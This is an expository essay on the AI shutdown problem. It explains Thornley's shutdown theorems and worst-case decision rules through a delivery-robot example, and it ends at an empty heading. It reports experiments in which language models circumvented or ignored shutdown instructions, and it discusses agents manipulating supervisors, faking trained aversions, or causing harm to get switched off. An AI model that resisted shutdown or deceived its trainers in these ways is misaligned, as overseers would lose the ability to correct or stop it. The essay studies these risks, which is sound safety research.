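# Maximin and ambiguity-averse decision rules under the shutdown impossibility theorems

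## The shutdown button, ambiguity and worst-case rules

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that this is harder than it sounds. Agents that meet some seemingly modest conditions will often try to control the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

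Discussions of the shutdown problem usually assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, for how good it considers that outcome, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Statisticians and economists have also developed more cautious rules for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. These rules rank options by how badly they could turn out. An agent that follows one of them might treat its shutdown button quite differently.

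### A robot and its button

The problem goes back to a workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). *Corrigibility* calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such an agent tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures, and builds only successors that people can also correct. Shutdown is the crudest correction, so it makes a convenient small model of the rest. Nobody was proposing to put literal buttons on real systems. Thornley's version is narrower, since it leaves out the repair of safety measures and the design of successors.

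Thornley's example is an agent called Robot. Robot has a goal, knows that people can shut it down, and is powerful enough to interfere, perhaps by disabling its off-switch. Thornley contrasts it with MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which has no idea that anyone could turn it off and no means of stopping them. Whether MuZero shuts down depends only on what people want. Whether Robot shuts down depends also on what Robot wants. ("Wants" is shorthand here. It is enough that Robot acts as if it wanted something.)

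Give Robot a job. Suppose it runs a medical warehouse at night, and its utility is the number of boxes it delivers by morning. If it keeps running it expects to deliver 100. If someone presses the button at midnight, it will have delivered only 20. Call what Robot expects after a press the pressed prospect, P, and what it expects without one the unpressed prospect, U. Thornley gives such an agent three actions. It can Leave the button alone, try to Prevent the press, or try to Cause it. Say that the chance of a press is 50% under Leave, 10% under Prevent and 90% under Cause. The expected number of boxes is then:

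- Prevent: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 92
- Leave: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60
- Cause: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28

Robot blocks the button. It needs no hatred of shutdown to do this, only an interest in boxes.

Rewarding Robot for shutting down is the obvious repair, but too large a reward makes it try to get its own button pressed. If its designers make a shutdown worth as much to it as 150 delivered boxes, the same calculation gives 105 for Prevent, 125 for Leave and 145 for Cause, so Robot chooses Cause. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent has an incentive to prevent the press if the value of shutdown is set too low, and to cause it if the value is set too high. They regard an agent that values shutdown too highly as potentially very dangerous, because if it cannot reach its own button, it might do harm on purpose so that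 its programmers press it. A reward worth exactly 100 boxes would remove both of Robot's incentives, but only for as long as the balance is exact.

Thornley calls an agent shutdown-averse if it reliably chooses Prevent and shutdown-seeking if it reliably chooses Cause. A solution has to avoid both.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing a button press because he does not assume that an agent does wrong by encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This is a fair point about an agent with good judgement, but the worry about deliberate harm is a reason to keep the ban for all other agents. Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show as much as people think. He argues that they imply a serious danger only with further assumptions about what the agent believes and how little it cares about human wishes.

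The experimental evidence is also thin. Thorstad examines a 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A DeepMind team found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions also explained how to comply. These models are now old, and confusion about the task may explain much of what they did. The theorems, by contrast, apply to any agent whose preferences have a certain structure, so we should look for a way around them in that structure.

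### What it is to prefer one prospect to another

At each time step in Thornley's model, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each next state. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, including whether and when the agent shuts down. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, based on the agent's own beliefs, which may be mistaken. Robot's P and U are both lotteries because a van can break down whether or not anyone has pressed the button.

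The basic relation is weak preference: the agent regards X as at least as good as Y. Thornley defines everything else from it.

- The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X.
- It is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other.
- It has a preferential gap between X and Y if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

Indifference and a preferential gap are easy to confuse, since in both cases the agent lacks a strict preference. They differ in how the agent responds to a small improvement in one option. If Robot is indifferent between loading the red van and loading the blue one, adding a single box to the red van's load makes it prefer the red van. A preferential gap, however, can survive a small improvement to either option. Suppose Robot has no preference between delivering 100 boxes and spending the night repairing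 the cold store, and still has none when the delivery is increased to 101 boxes. Robot then has a preferential gap between the delivery and the repair.

This difference matters in practice for a shutdown button. If an agent is merely indifferent between P and U, one more box on either side gives it a reason to prefer one outcome of the button to the other. An agent with a gap between P and U could still have no preference after the box is added. This is part of the appeal of incomplete preferences, meaning preferences with such gaps, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends at length.

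### Risk and ambiguity

So far Robot has had one definite probability for everything, but often no such number is available. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) begins with a couple, John and Lisa, who want to know their chances of developing heart disease within ten years. Both are 70, both smoke, and they have the same cholesterol and blood pressure. They consult five online calculators, which put John's risk between 25% and 53% and Lisa's between 11% and 27%. The estimates vary this much even though there are a great many past heart patients to count. There is far less data on wars and financial crises.

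Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities are known or calculable, and of ambiguity when the agent has no single probability for an event. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the classic demonstration that the difference affects people's choices. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) uses the following numbers for it. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each black or red, but you don't know how many are of each colour. You name a colour, draw one ball, and win $100 if the ball is that colour.

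Many people do not care which colour they bet on, but they would much rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single assignment of probabilities is consistent with these preferences. If you would rather bet on black from urn A than from urn B, you must think the probability of black in urn B is below one half. By the same reasoning, you must think the same of red. But the ball is certain to be one or the other, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. Ellsberg concluded that such choices do not reveal probabilities, even roughly. He also did not think the people who made them were confused, since they chose deliberately and followed a rule that one could write down.

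Gilboa and Marinacci think the urn example is misleadingly neat. They accept that its symmetry makes 50% a tempting answer, since you know nothing that favours red over black. But the question of whether the globe will warm by at least four degrees in the next ten years also has two possible answers, and there is no symmetry between them. If ignorance justified 50% for four degrees, it would equally justify 50% for five. In most real cases, we know too much for symmetry to apply but not enough to single out one probability. The chance that a particular supervisor will press Robot's button on a particular strange night looks much more like the climate case than the urn.

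### Judging by the worst case

The older of the two cautious rules is maximin. For each option, find the worst outcome it could possibly lead to. Then choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Writing V for the worst-case value of an option X,

V(X) = the lowest utility among the outcomes that X could produce.

Probabilities play no part, except that an outcome with no chance of happening does not count.

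Statisticians usually call the rule minimax because they speak of minimising the greatest loss, while economists speak of maximising the lowest utility, which is the same rule with the sign reversed. Abraham Wald brought it into statistical decision theory in work that culminated in a 1950 book, according to his MacTutor biography. Historians differ over how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper. Wald thought the rule reasonable when a prior (a starting probability distribution) "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter", as quoted by Gilboa and Schmeidler. Here, "pure maximin" refers to this rule, as distinct from its successor.

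Pure maximin ignores so much information that it cannot account for Ellsberg's urns. All four bets have the same worst outcome, winning nothing, so an agent using pure maximin would be indifferent between them, even if it knew that urn A holds exactly 50 black balls.

Maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in final form in 1989, keeps whatever probabilities the agent does have. Its ingredients are these. There is a set of states, which are the ways the world might be as far as the agent knows (the composition of urn B, for instance). An option, or act, f assigns to each state s a lottery f(s), and u(f(s)) is the expected utility of that lottery. Finally there is a set of priors, C, containing every probability distribution over the states that the agent treats as admissible. The value of an option is

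V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states. In words: take an option, work out its expected utility under every prior in C, and keep the lowest figure. Do this for each option and choose the one whose lowest figure is highest. Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, explains the name in just this way, as a maximum over choices of a minimum over distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler also require C to be closed, which guarantees that there is a lowest figure to find, and convex, which means that any average of two admissible priors is itself admissible. They derive the whole rule from conditions on preference, the most distinctive of which weakens the usual independence condition of expected utility theory.

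Suppose that in the urn example winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, and the agent thinks urn B holds between 30 and 70 black balls. Under this rule, a bet on black from urn B is worth 0.3, because the least favourable prior has 30 black balls. A bet on red is also worth 0.3, because its least favourable prior has 70 black balls. Either bet on urn A is worth 0.5, so the agent prefers urn A whichever colour it bets on, which is Ellsberg's pattern. Knox notes that this pattern requires C to include a distribution on which black balls outnumber red and another on which red outnumber black.

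The agent used a different prior for each bet, unlike a pessimist with one fixed belief. A person convinced that urn B was short of black balls would gladly bet on red. Much of what is peculiar about maxmin expected utility comes from switching priors between bets.

The caution has a drawback, as an example from *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) shows. A bag holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. People prefer a $1 bet on red to a $1 bet on blue, although blue would be likelier, at 35%, if the 70 were split evenly. Most of them also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If C contains every possible split and utility is measured in dollars, the formula matches both preferences, giving 0.30 for red and 0 for blue, and 0.70 for "blue or yellow" and 0.30 for "red or yellow".

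### One night's deliveries under three rules

In the warehouse example, Robot has to get medicine to a clinic, and the hill road may be open or flooded. Robot can send everything by van over the hill, which delivers 100 boxes if the road is open and none if it is flooded. It can split the load between the van and the railway, which delivers 70 boxes if the road is open and 30 if it is flooded. Or it can use only the railway, which delivers 35 boxes either way. A plan like the last one, which has the same result in every ambiguous state, is called a constant act.

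The forecasts put the probability that the road is open between 0.4 and 0.8. An expected-utility agent has to use a single probability, say 0.6. An agent using maxmin expected utility keeps the whole range as its set C.

| Plan | Road open | Road flooded | Expected utility at 0.6 | Lowest expected utility, 0.4 to 0.8 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Split load | 70 | 30 | 54 | 46 | 30 |
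| Railway | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The expected-utility agent sends the van. The maxmin expected-utility agent splits the load, because at the least favourable admissible probability, 0.4, the split load is worth 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46 and the van only 40. The pure maximin agent uses the railway, and would still use it even if the chance of a flood were one in a million.

The size of C determines how cautious the agent in the middle is. If C contains only the prior 0.6, the minimum is over a single value, so the formula gives the ordinary expected utilities, 60, 54 and 35. Gilboa and Marinacci state that C has exactly one member if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy the usual independence condition.

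If C contains every distribution over the two states, it includes the priors that give a flood or an open road probability 1. The prior that puts all its weight on a plan's worst state gives an expected utility equal to the plan's utility in that state. No other prior can give less, since an average is never lower than the lowest number in it. So V(f) is the utility of f in its worst state, and the three plans score 0, 30 and 35. This is maximin over states. Between the extremes, Robot's choice depends on the lowest probability that any prior in C gives to an open road. Above 0.5 it sends the van, between 0.125 and 0.5 it splits the load, and below 0.125 it retreats to the railway. *Great Expectations. Part II* describes maxmin expected utility as in a sense a hybrid of expected utility and maximin, and in the warehouse example the rule moves from the first to the second as C grows.

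Pure maximin is cautious about both ambiguity and known risks, while maximin over states is cautious only about ambiguity and averages over known risks in the ordinary way. Suppose a fourth plan uses a courier who avoids the hill altogether. Long records show that she arrives with 50 boxes 99 times in 100, and that otherwise nothing gets through. The plan is worth 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 in both states of the road, so a maxmin expected-utility agent values it at 49.5 however large C is, and prefers it to the railway. A pure maximin agent values it at 0, because the courier might not arrive.

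If Robot has a definite probability for the shutdown button being pressed, the press belongs inside a lottery, as in Thornley's model, and a maxmin expected-utility agent averages over it like any other risk. If Robot has no such probability, the press is one of the ambiguous states, and the minimum applies to it. Under pure maximin, it matters only whether a press is possible.

Worst-case reasoning might keep an agent from wanting to control its shutdown button. If the worst possible outcome is the same whatever Robot does to the button, a Robot that cares only about the worst case gains nothing by touching it. But shutdown might itself be the worst outcome, and then any remaining chance of it could determine everything Robot does.

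## What the three shutdown theorems assume and prove

Two sets of theorems make the shutdown problem precise. Soares and colleagues proved the older set for agents that maximise expected utility, and Thornley proved the newer set for a much wider class of agents. The older set is easier to start with because its argument reduces to comparing three sums.

In the older model, the agent acts once, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. If nobody has pressed it, the agent's utility comes from its ordinary goal. If somebody has, the agent gets a fixed reward, c, for shutting down. Interfering with the button makes the agent do worse at its ordinary goal.

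Suppose interfering costs Robot enough time to lose five boxes. Its unpressed prospect is then worth 100 if it leaves the button alone and 95 if it meddles. As before, the chance of a press is 50% under Leave, 10% under Prevent and 90% under Cause. The expected utilities are:

- Prevent: 0.1c + 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 + 0.1c
- Leave: 0.5c + 0.5 × 100 = 50 + 0.5c
- Cause: 0.9c + 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 + 0.9c

Prevent beats Leave whenever c is below 88.75, and Cause beats Leave whenever c is above 101.25. Soares and colleagues prove that such a lower threshold exists for any action that sacrifices value to make a press less likely, and such an upper threshold for any action that sacrifices value to make a press more likely. The lower threshold is v − qχ/δ, where χ is the value the agent loses by interfering, v is the value of the unpressed prospect after that loss, q is the chance of no press if the agent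 does not interfere, and δ is the amount by which interfering lowers the chance of a press. For Robot this gives 95 − (0.5 × 5)/0.4 = 88.75.

Between the two thresholds Robot leaves the button alone, so the reward does not have to be exact. But this safe range narrows as Robot has to give up fewer boxes to interfere. If it gives up one box instead of five, the range is only 97.75 to 100.25. Designers have almost no room for error with an agent that is good at finding ways to interfere that sacrifice little, and the value they have to match changes whenever Robot's prospects do.

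The same reasoning applies to choices that don't involve a shutdown button. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the results with a gambler who has an even chance of winning $100 or $10, which is worth $55 on average. The casino offers to cut the larger prize to $90 and raise its probability to 75%. The new gamble is worth $70 on average, so the gambler should accept. If both prizes were $100, the gambler could never gain by giving up part of one to change the odds.

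Thornley's theorems are meant to cover agents that do not average utilities as well as those that do. Their conditions therefore concern preferences, and utility does not appear in the first two theorems.

### The setting of the First Theorem

Thornley models the agent as if it had beliefs about which trajectories would follow from each action in each state, with one probability function per action. This is a strong assumption for our purposes because it rules out ambiguity. Robot must assign a precise probability to whether the shutdown button will be pressed, even on a strange night with an unfamiliar supervisor.

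He also assumes that the agent never chooses an action if it strictly prefers another available action, and that it may choose at random when it has no strict preference.

The First Theorem concerns what he calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three actions:

- Leave, after which the agent's probability for a press is g;
- Prevent, after which it is f, which is lower than g and may be 0;
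- Cause, after which it is h, which is higher than g and may be 1.

Only two states can follow: someone presses the button and the agent shuts down immediately, or nobody does and the agent carries on. The action changes only the chance of reaching each state, so the agent gives up nothing by interfering with the button, unlike in the example with the five boxes.

This is deliberately artificial. Outside such a state, an agent may have good reasons to change the chance of a press. For example, a Robot that does its job well will presumably give its supervisors less cause to press the button. Isolating the effect on the button lets us see whether the agent cares about the press itself.

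### Six conditions on preference

Option Set Independence requires the agent's preference between two lotteries to stay the same whatever other options are available. If Robot weakly prefers the hill road to the railway when those are the only routes, it must still weakly prefer the hill road to the railway when a ferry is also available. This condition lets us speak of "Robot's preference between X and Y" without listing the other options.

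Backward Induction requires the agent to value its present actions by thinking one step ahead. For each action and each state that might come next, it predicts which lottery it would then choose, or get without choosing. Suppose Robot knows that it will send the van over the hill if nobody presses the button. It must then treat Prevent as a 10% chance of stopping at midnight and a 90% chance of sending the van. It may not assume a better plan that it knows it would not follow. Robot need not ignore the past, because the lotteries are over whole trajectories, including what has already happened.

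Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation requires Robot not to care whether it has tried to influence the pressing of the button. For example, if nobody presses the button on either of two nights, and Robot delivers the same 100 boxes at the same times on both, it must be indifferent between them even if it tried to jam the button at eleven o'clock on only one of them. Robot may still care a great deal about whether someone presses the button.

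The fourth condition is Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. If Robot is indifferent between delivering by the red van (X) and by the blue van (Y), it must also be indifferent to how a given amount of probability is split between them. For example, if Z is a breakdown at the depot, Robot must be indifferent between 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z, because the second lottery only moves probability from the blue van to the red. X and Y may themselves be lotteries. Thorstad describes the condition as a weakened independence axiom. Gilboa and Schmeidler also weaken independence to get maxmin expected utility, but in a different way.

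Transitivity requires that if Robot weakly prefers the hill road to the railway, and the railway to the ferry, it weakly prefers the hill road to the ferry.

Under Better Chances, for any lotteries X and Y and any probabilities p greater than q, the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y. So Robot prefers delivering 100 boxes to delivering 20 if and only if it prefers a 90% chance of delivering 100 to a 50% chance of delivering 100, where it delivers 20 otherwise in both cases.

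Both preferences in Better Chances are strict, but Thorstad restates both as weak, so that if X is at least as good as Y, a higher chance of X is at least as good as a lower one. An agent could satisfy that version and still be indifferent between a 90% chance of the better outcome and a 50% chance. It would then have no reason to choose Prevent reliably, and the proof of the First Theorem would fail.

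### How the First Theorem follows

Thornley proves that an agent that meets all six conditions and prefers its unpressed prospect U to its pressed prospect P will be shutdown-averse, reliably choosing Prevent. If it instead prefers P to U, it will be shutdown-seeking, reliably choosing Cause.

Most of the proof deals with a small complication. A trajectory includes the agent's own actions, so each prospect strictly has three versions, one each for Leave, Prevent and Cause. U(Leave) is what the agent expects if it chooses Leave and nobody presses the button, and P(Leave) is what it expects if it chooses Leave and somebody does. The same notation applies to Prevent and Cause. The argument for the shutdown-averse case runs as follows.

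1. By Backward Induction, the agent treats Prevent as the lottery fP(Prevent) + (1 − f)U(Prevent), and Leave as the lottery gP(Leave) + (1 − g)U(Leave).
2. The agent's action affects only the chance of a press. So U(Prevent) and U(Leave) give the same probabilities to trajectories that match in everything except whether the agent chose Prevent or Leave. By Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, the agent is indifferent between each matching pair of trajectories. By Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, it is therefore indifferent between U(Prevent) and U(Leave) as wholes. The same goes for P(Prevent) and P(Leave).
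3. By Transitivity, if the agent prefers any one version of U to the matching version of P, it prefers every version of U to the matching version of P. In particular, it prefers U(Leave) to P(Leave).
4. Now consider a mixed lottery, fP(Leave) + (1 − f)U(Leave). It has the low chance of a press that comes with Prevent, but trajectories in which the agent chose Leave. Since f is lower than g, Better Chances implies that the agent prefers the mixed lottery to Leave.
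5. The mixed lottery differs from Prevent only by swapping prospects between which the agent is indifferent. So, by Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, the agent is indifferent between the two. By Transitivity, it prefers Prevent to Leave.
6. The same reasoning shows that it prefers Prevent to Cause. By the assumption linking preference to choice, it reliably chooses Prevent.

The proof relies on Option Set Independence throughout. The agent cannot choose the mixed lottery in step 4, so we could infer nothing from the comparison if the agent's preferences depended on which options were available. The case where the agent prefers P to U is symmetric, with h in place of f.

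Better Chances is the only condition that leads from a preference for U to a preference for interference. The others specify what the agent is comparing and remove irrelevant differences. None of the conditions depends on how strong the agent's preference is, so Robot will jam the button even if it expects to deliver only one extra box by staying on and jamming would lower the chance of a press only from 50% to 49.9%.

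An agent can avoid the proof's conclusion by having no preference between U and P. Better Chances works in both directions, so such an agent also has no preference between Prevent and Leave, and does not reliably choose either. The proof leaves open whether we could build a useful agent that never prefers U to P or P to U.

### Why a useful agent will usually have a preference

The Second Theorem makes this look unlikely. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, the condition that the agent weakly prefers at least one of any two lotteries to the other. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, such as Robot's gap between making deliveries and repairing the cold store.

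If an agent satisfies the three conditions and lacks a preference between X and Y, then any option it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and any option it ranks below one it also ranks below the other.

By Completeness, an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y is indifferent between them. Let X+ be something the agent prefers to X. It weakly prefers X+ to X, and X to Y, so by Transitivity it weakly prefers X+ to Y. If it also weakly preferred Y to X+, then, since it weakly prefers X to Y, Transitivity would imply that it weakly prefers X to X+. That contradicts the assumption that it prefers X+ to X. So it strictly prefers X+ to Y. The other cases go the same way.

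To apply this to shutdown, Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its trajectory can be short, meaning it shuts down early, or long, and it can discover 0 to 5 facts in either case. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer between trajectories of the same length.

This gives 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. Suppose the agent has no preference between the short trajectory with 3 facts and the long trajectory with 3 facts. It prefers the long trajectory with 4 facts to the long one with 3, so by the Second Theorem it also prefers the long one with 4 to the short one with 3. For the same reason, it prefers the short one with 3 to the long one with 2. So for each short trajectory, there is at most one long trajectory where the agent lacks a preference between the two. Since there are six short trajectories, the agent can lack a preference in at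 most 6 of the 36 pairs and must have one in at least 30.

An agent that cares only about the number of facts reaches this maximum. It is indifferent between a short and a long trajectory with the same number of facts. Of the other 30 pairs, it prefers the long trajectory in 15 and the short one in 15. If it could choose how long to run, it would favour shutdown about as often as it would avoid it, depending on how many facts each trajectory contained.

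Thornley admits that the agent in the example is simpler than any real one, since a useful fact-finder need only generally prefer more facts to fewer. But the argument requires very little. Thornley shows in an essay on incomplete preferences that if an agent prefers even one long trajectory to another, it can be indifferent between any given short trajectory and at most one of them. The more preferences the agent has among trajectories of the same length, the more it must have between trajectories of different lengths.

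### Patience and the price of staying on

The discussion so far has assumed that interfering with the button uses no resources. In practice, it would take time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal, which gives the agent what Thornley calls resource-preserving reasons to leave the button alone. If interfering took enough resources, an agent might prefer U to P and still never interfere.

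The Third Theorem concerns how much protection these costs provide. It assumes that a numerical utility can represent how far the agent achieves its goal at each timestep. In the trajectory ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, for example, the agent gets 6, then 2, and then shuts down because someone has pressed the button. The theorem also assumes Pareto Indifference, the condition that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utility at every timestep and someone presses the button at the same time in both. This lets the list of numbers stand in for the trajectory.

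Patience means being willing to accept less now for the sake of more later. Suppose the fact-finder could have any of these trajectories:

- Steady: ⟨50, 50⟩
- Delayed: ⟨40, 65⟩
- Rushed: ⟨60, 35⟩
- Stopped: ⟨50, shutdown⟩

A reasonably patient agent prefers Delayed to Steady, since Delayed yields 10 fewer facts now but 15 more later. It prefers Steady to Rushed, since Rushed yields 10 more facts now but 15 fewer later. By Completeness, it must prefer Steady to Stopped, prefer Stopped to Steady, or be indifferent between them.

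Whatever its preference between Steady and Stopped, the agent would give up something to control whether it shuts down. If it prefers Steady to Stopped, then by Transitivity it also prefers Delayed to Stopped, so it would accept 10 fewer facts at the first timestep in return for not shutting down at the second. If it prefers Stopped to Steady, it also prefers Stopped to Rushed, so it would accept 10 fewer facts at the first timestep in return for shutting down. If it is indifferent between Steady and Stopped, both results follow.

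The same argument works for longer trajectories. Let a, b and c be any stretches of utilities before, between and after the two timesteps that matter, at which the agent would ordinarily get x and y. The four trajectories become:

- Steady: ⟨a, x, b, y, c⟩
- Delayed: ⟨a, x − d, b, y + m, c⟩
- Rushed: ⟨a, x + d, b, y − n, c⟩
- Stopped: ⟨a, x, b, shutdown⟩

Here d is the amount at stake now, while m and n are what the agent gains or loses later in exchange. If the agent is patient enough to prefer Delayed to Steady and Steady to Rushed, it must prefer Delayed to Stopped or Stopped to Rushed. The more patient the agent, the larger d can be for a given m and n, and so the more the agent would give up now to control the button.

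Thornley's own example involves a bigger sacrifice. A useful fact-finder should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second timestep to discovering 50 at the first, so it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose it is also indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, because a timestep in which it discovers nothing is worth no more than being off. Then it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, which means it would give up all 50 facts at the first timestep to avoid a shutdown at the second.

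He concludes that we cannot count on a capable agent to leave its shutdown button alone just because interfering would use up resources. The theorem itself is about preferences between trajectories, and he says only that it suggests the agent would be willing to use resources to control the button. Inferring that willingness from the preferences seems reasonable if the agent can get the trajectory it prefers with certainty.

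The Third Theorem involves no probabilities. The agent compares one complete trajectory with another, knowing exactly what each contains. The Second Theorem applies to every lottery, but all 36 pairs in its example consist of trajectories that would occur with certainty if chosen. A decision rule that departs from expected utility only in how it handles risk or ambiguity will therefore rank the trajectories in both theorems' examples as expected utility does.

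Trying to stop someone from pressing a button usually only makes a press less likely, so the agent is choosing between lotteries. We cannot infer what it will do from how it ranks trajectories that are certain to occur unless we also know how it responds to changes in probability. The First Theorem uses Better Chances to make this connection.

| Condition | First Theorem | Second Theorem | Third Theorem |
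|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | yes | yes | yes |
| Transitivity | yes | yes | yes |
| Backward Induction | yes | | |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | yes | | |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | yes | | |
| Better Chances | yes | | |
| Completeness | | yes | yes |
| Pareto Indifference | | | yes |
| Patience | | | yes |

### Training an aversion to button manipulation

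Thornley intends the theorems to guide the search for solutions. An agent that is certain not to interfere with its button must violate at least one of the conditions. For each condition, we can ask whether it is feasible to train a useful agent that violates it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent under control. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

The natural assumption to question first is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. We could instead train Robot to dislike interfering with its button, which would give it a reason to leave the button alone even when it would rather stay on.

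Robot's aversion to manipulating the button might not be general enough. Suppose we put Robot in a room where it can block a person's way to the button, and give it a lower reward whenever it does. After enough practice, it always lets the person through, but it may have learned only not to block people's way. It could still hide behaviour that people would dislike, talk them out of pressing the button with misleading arguments, get another agent to do the blocking, or build a decoy button. Even if we trained against each of these, we wouldn't know whether the aversion covered other tricks. "Button manipulation" has no simple definition, so the agent is more likely to learn a list of forbidden tricks than the general idea.

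Thornley adds two difficulties in the essay on incomplete preferences. Trainers may reward some kinds of manipulation because they fail to notice them. And an agent that understands it is in training may pretend to have the aversion so that trainers don't actually instil it.

Soares and colleagues had already objected to adding penalties for deception and manipulation to an agent's utility function. An agent that still gains from manipulating people has a reason to look for methods the penalty does not cover. They compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

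The aversion might also be too weak. Suppose Robot dislikes interfering with the button as much as it would dislike losing 40 boxes. On an ordinary night, when interfering has no other downside, Prevent is worth 92 − 40 = 52 and Leave is worth 60, so Robot leaves the button alone. In an emergency where Robot could deliver 500 boxes if nobody stops it, Leave is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 500 = 260 and Prevent is worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 500 − 40 = 412, so Robot interferes. If all of Robot's training took place on ordinary nights, it would not have revealed this behavior.

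Recent tests give some support to the worry about generality. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on a set of software-repair tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. But the failure rate of the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B rose from 0.9% on the software-repair tasks to 11.7% on the command-line tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 complied every time on the command-line tasks when it could check signatures, but failed to comply 23% of the time in a smaller set of runs on the same tasks without the signature check.

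These figures show that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. They provide less evidence about manipulation, since the tests measured whether a model stopped when asked, not whether it tried to influence whether it was asked. Some of the failures reflected reasonable doubts about where a request came from, but in the developer sessions, about 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine.

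Thorstad objects that we would need to train this particular aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore people's requests to stop, and he sees no argument that it would be. An agent that respects human wishes may already violate the condition once somebody has asked it to shut down. He is right that the theorems do not show that disobedience is likely. But Thornley's complaint is that nobody could be confident a trained aversion would hold, and that still applies even if most agents turn out to be well behaved.

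### The remaining conditions

An agent can violate Option Set Independence if its designers keep adjusting the reward for shutdown to match the best it could achieve by staying on. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, proposed such a correction. Suppose the best Robot can do if no one presses the shutdown button is to deliver 60 boxes. The correction makes shutdown worth 60 too, so Robot is indifferent between them. If a second van arrives and Robot could now deliver 100, shutdown becomes worth 100, and Robot prefers it to delivering 60. Adding a third option has changed Robot's preference between the original two.

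Thornley sees some promise in this, but Soares and colleagues found serious faults in the version they studied. Before the button is pressed, such an agent acts exactly as if nobody will ever press it, so it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure the machines it builds stop on command.

The agent also has an incentive to arrange for its button to be pressed. Suppose it will get a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press would be 10. The correction raises the reward for shutdown to match, so the agent values the whole arrangement at 10 and builds the arm.

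Thornley himself would give up the completeness condition, as he argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) have tried training small agents and a language model along those lines.

Designers could make the agent less patient by giving it less reward for facts discovered later, so that preventing a future shutdown would seldom be worth the trouble. But an agent with no patience would be nearly useless, because it would do whatever earned the most reward at the next timestep. Making the agent patient enough to be more useful also increases how much it would give up to control the button. The approach works only if interfering with the button always requires giving up more than that.

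Thornley discusses the other conditions briefly. He argues that an agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and that it is hard to see how such an agent would be useful. It might be possible to train useful agents that violate Transitivity or Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, but he does not see how this would stop them from interfering with the button. He defends Better Chances in a single sentence, saying that it seems like a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty. This condition needs a longer defense, because the First Theorem depends heavily on it and statisticians have seriously defended a rule that ignores probabilities altogether.

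## Pure maximin and the shutdown button

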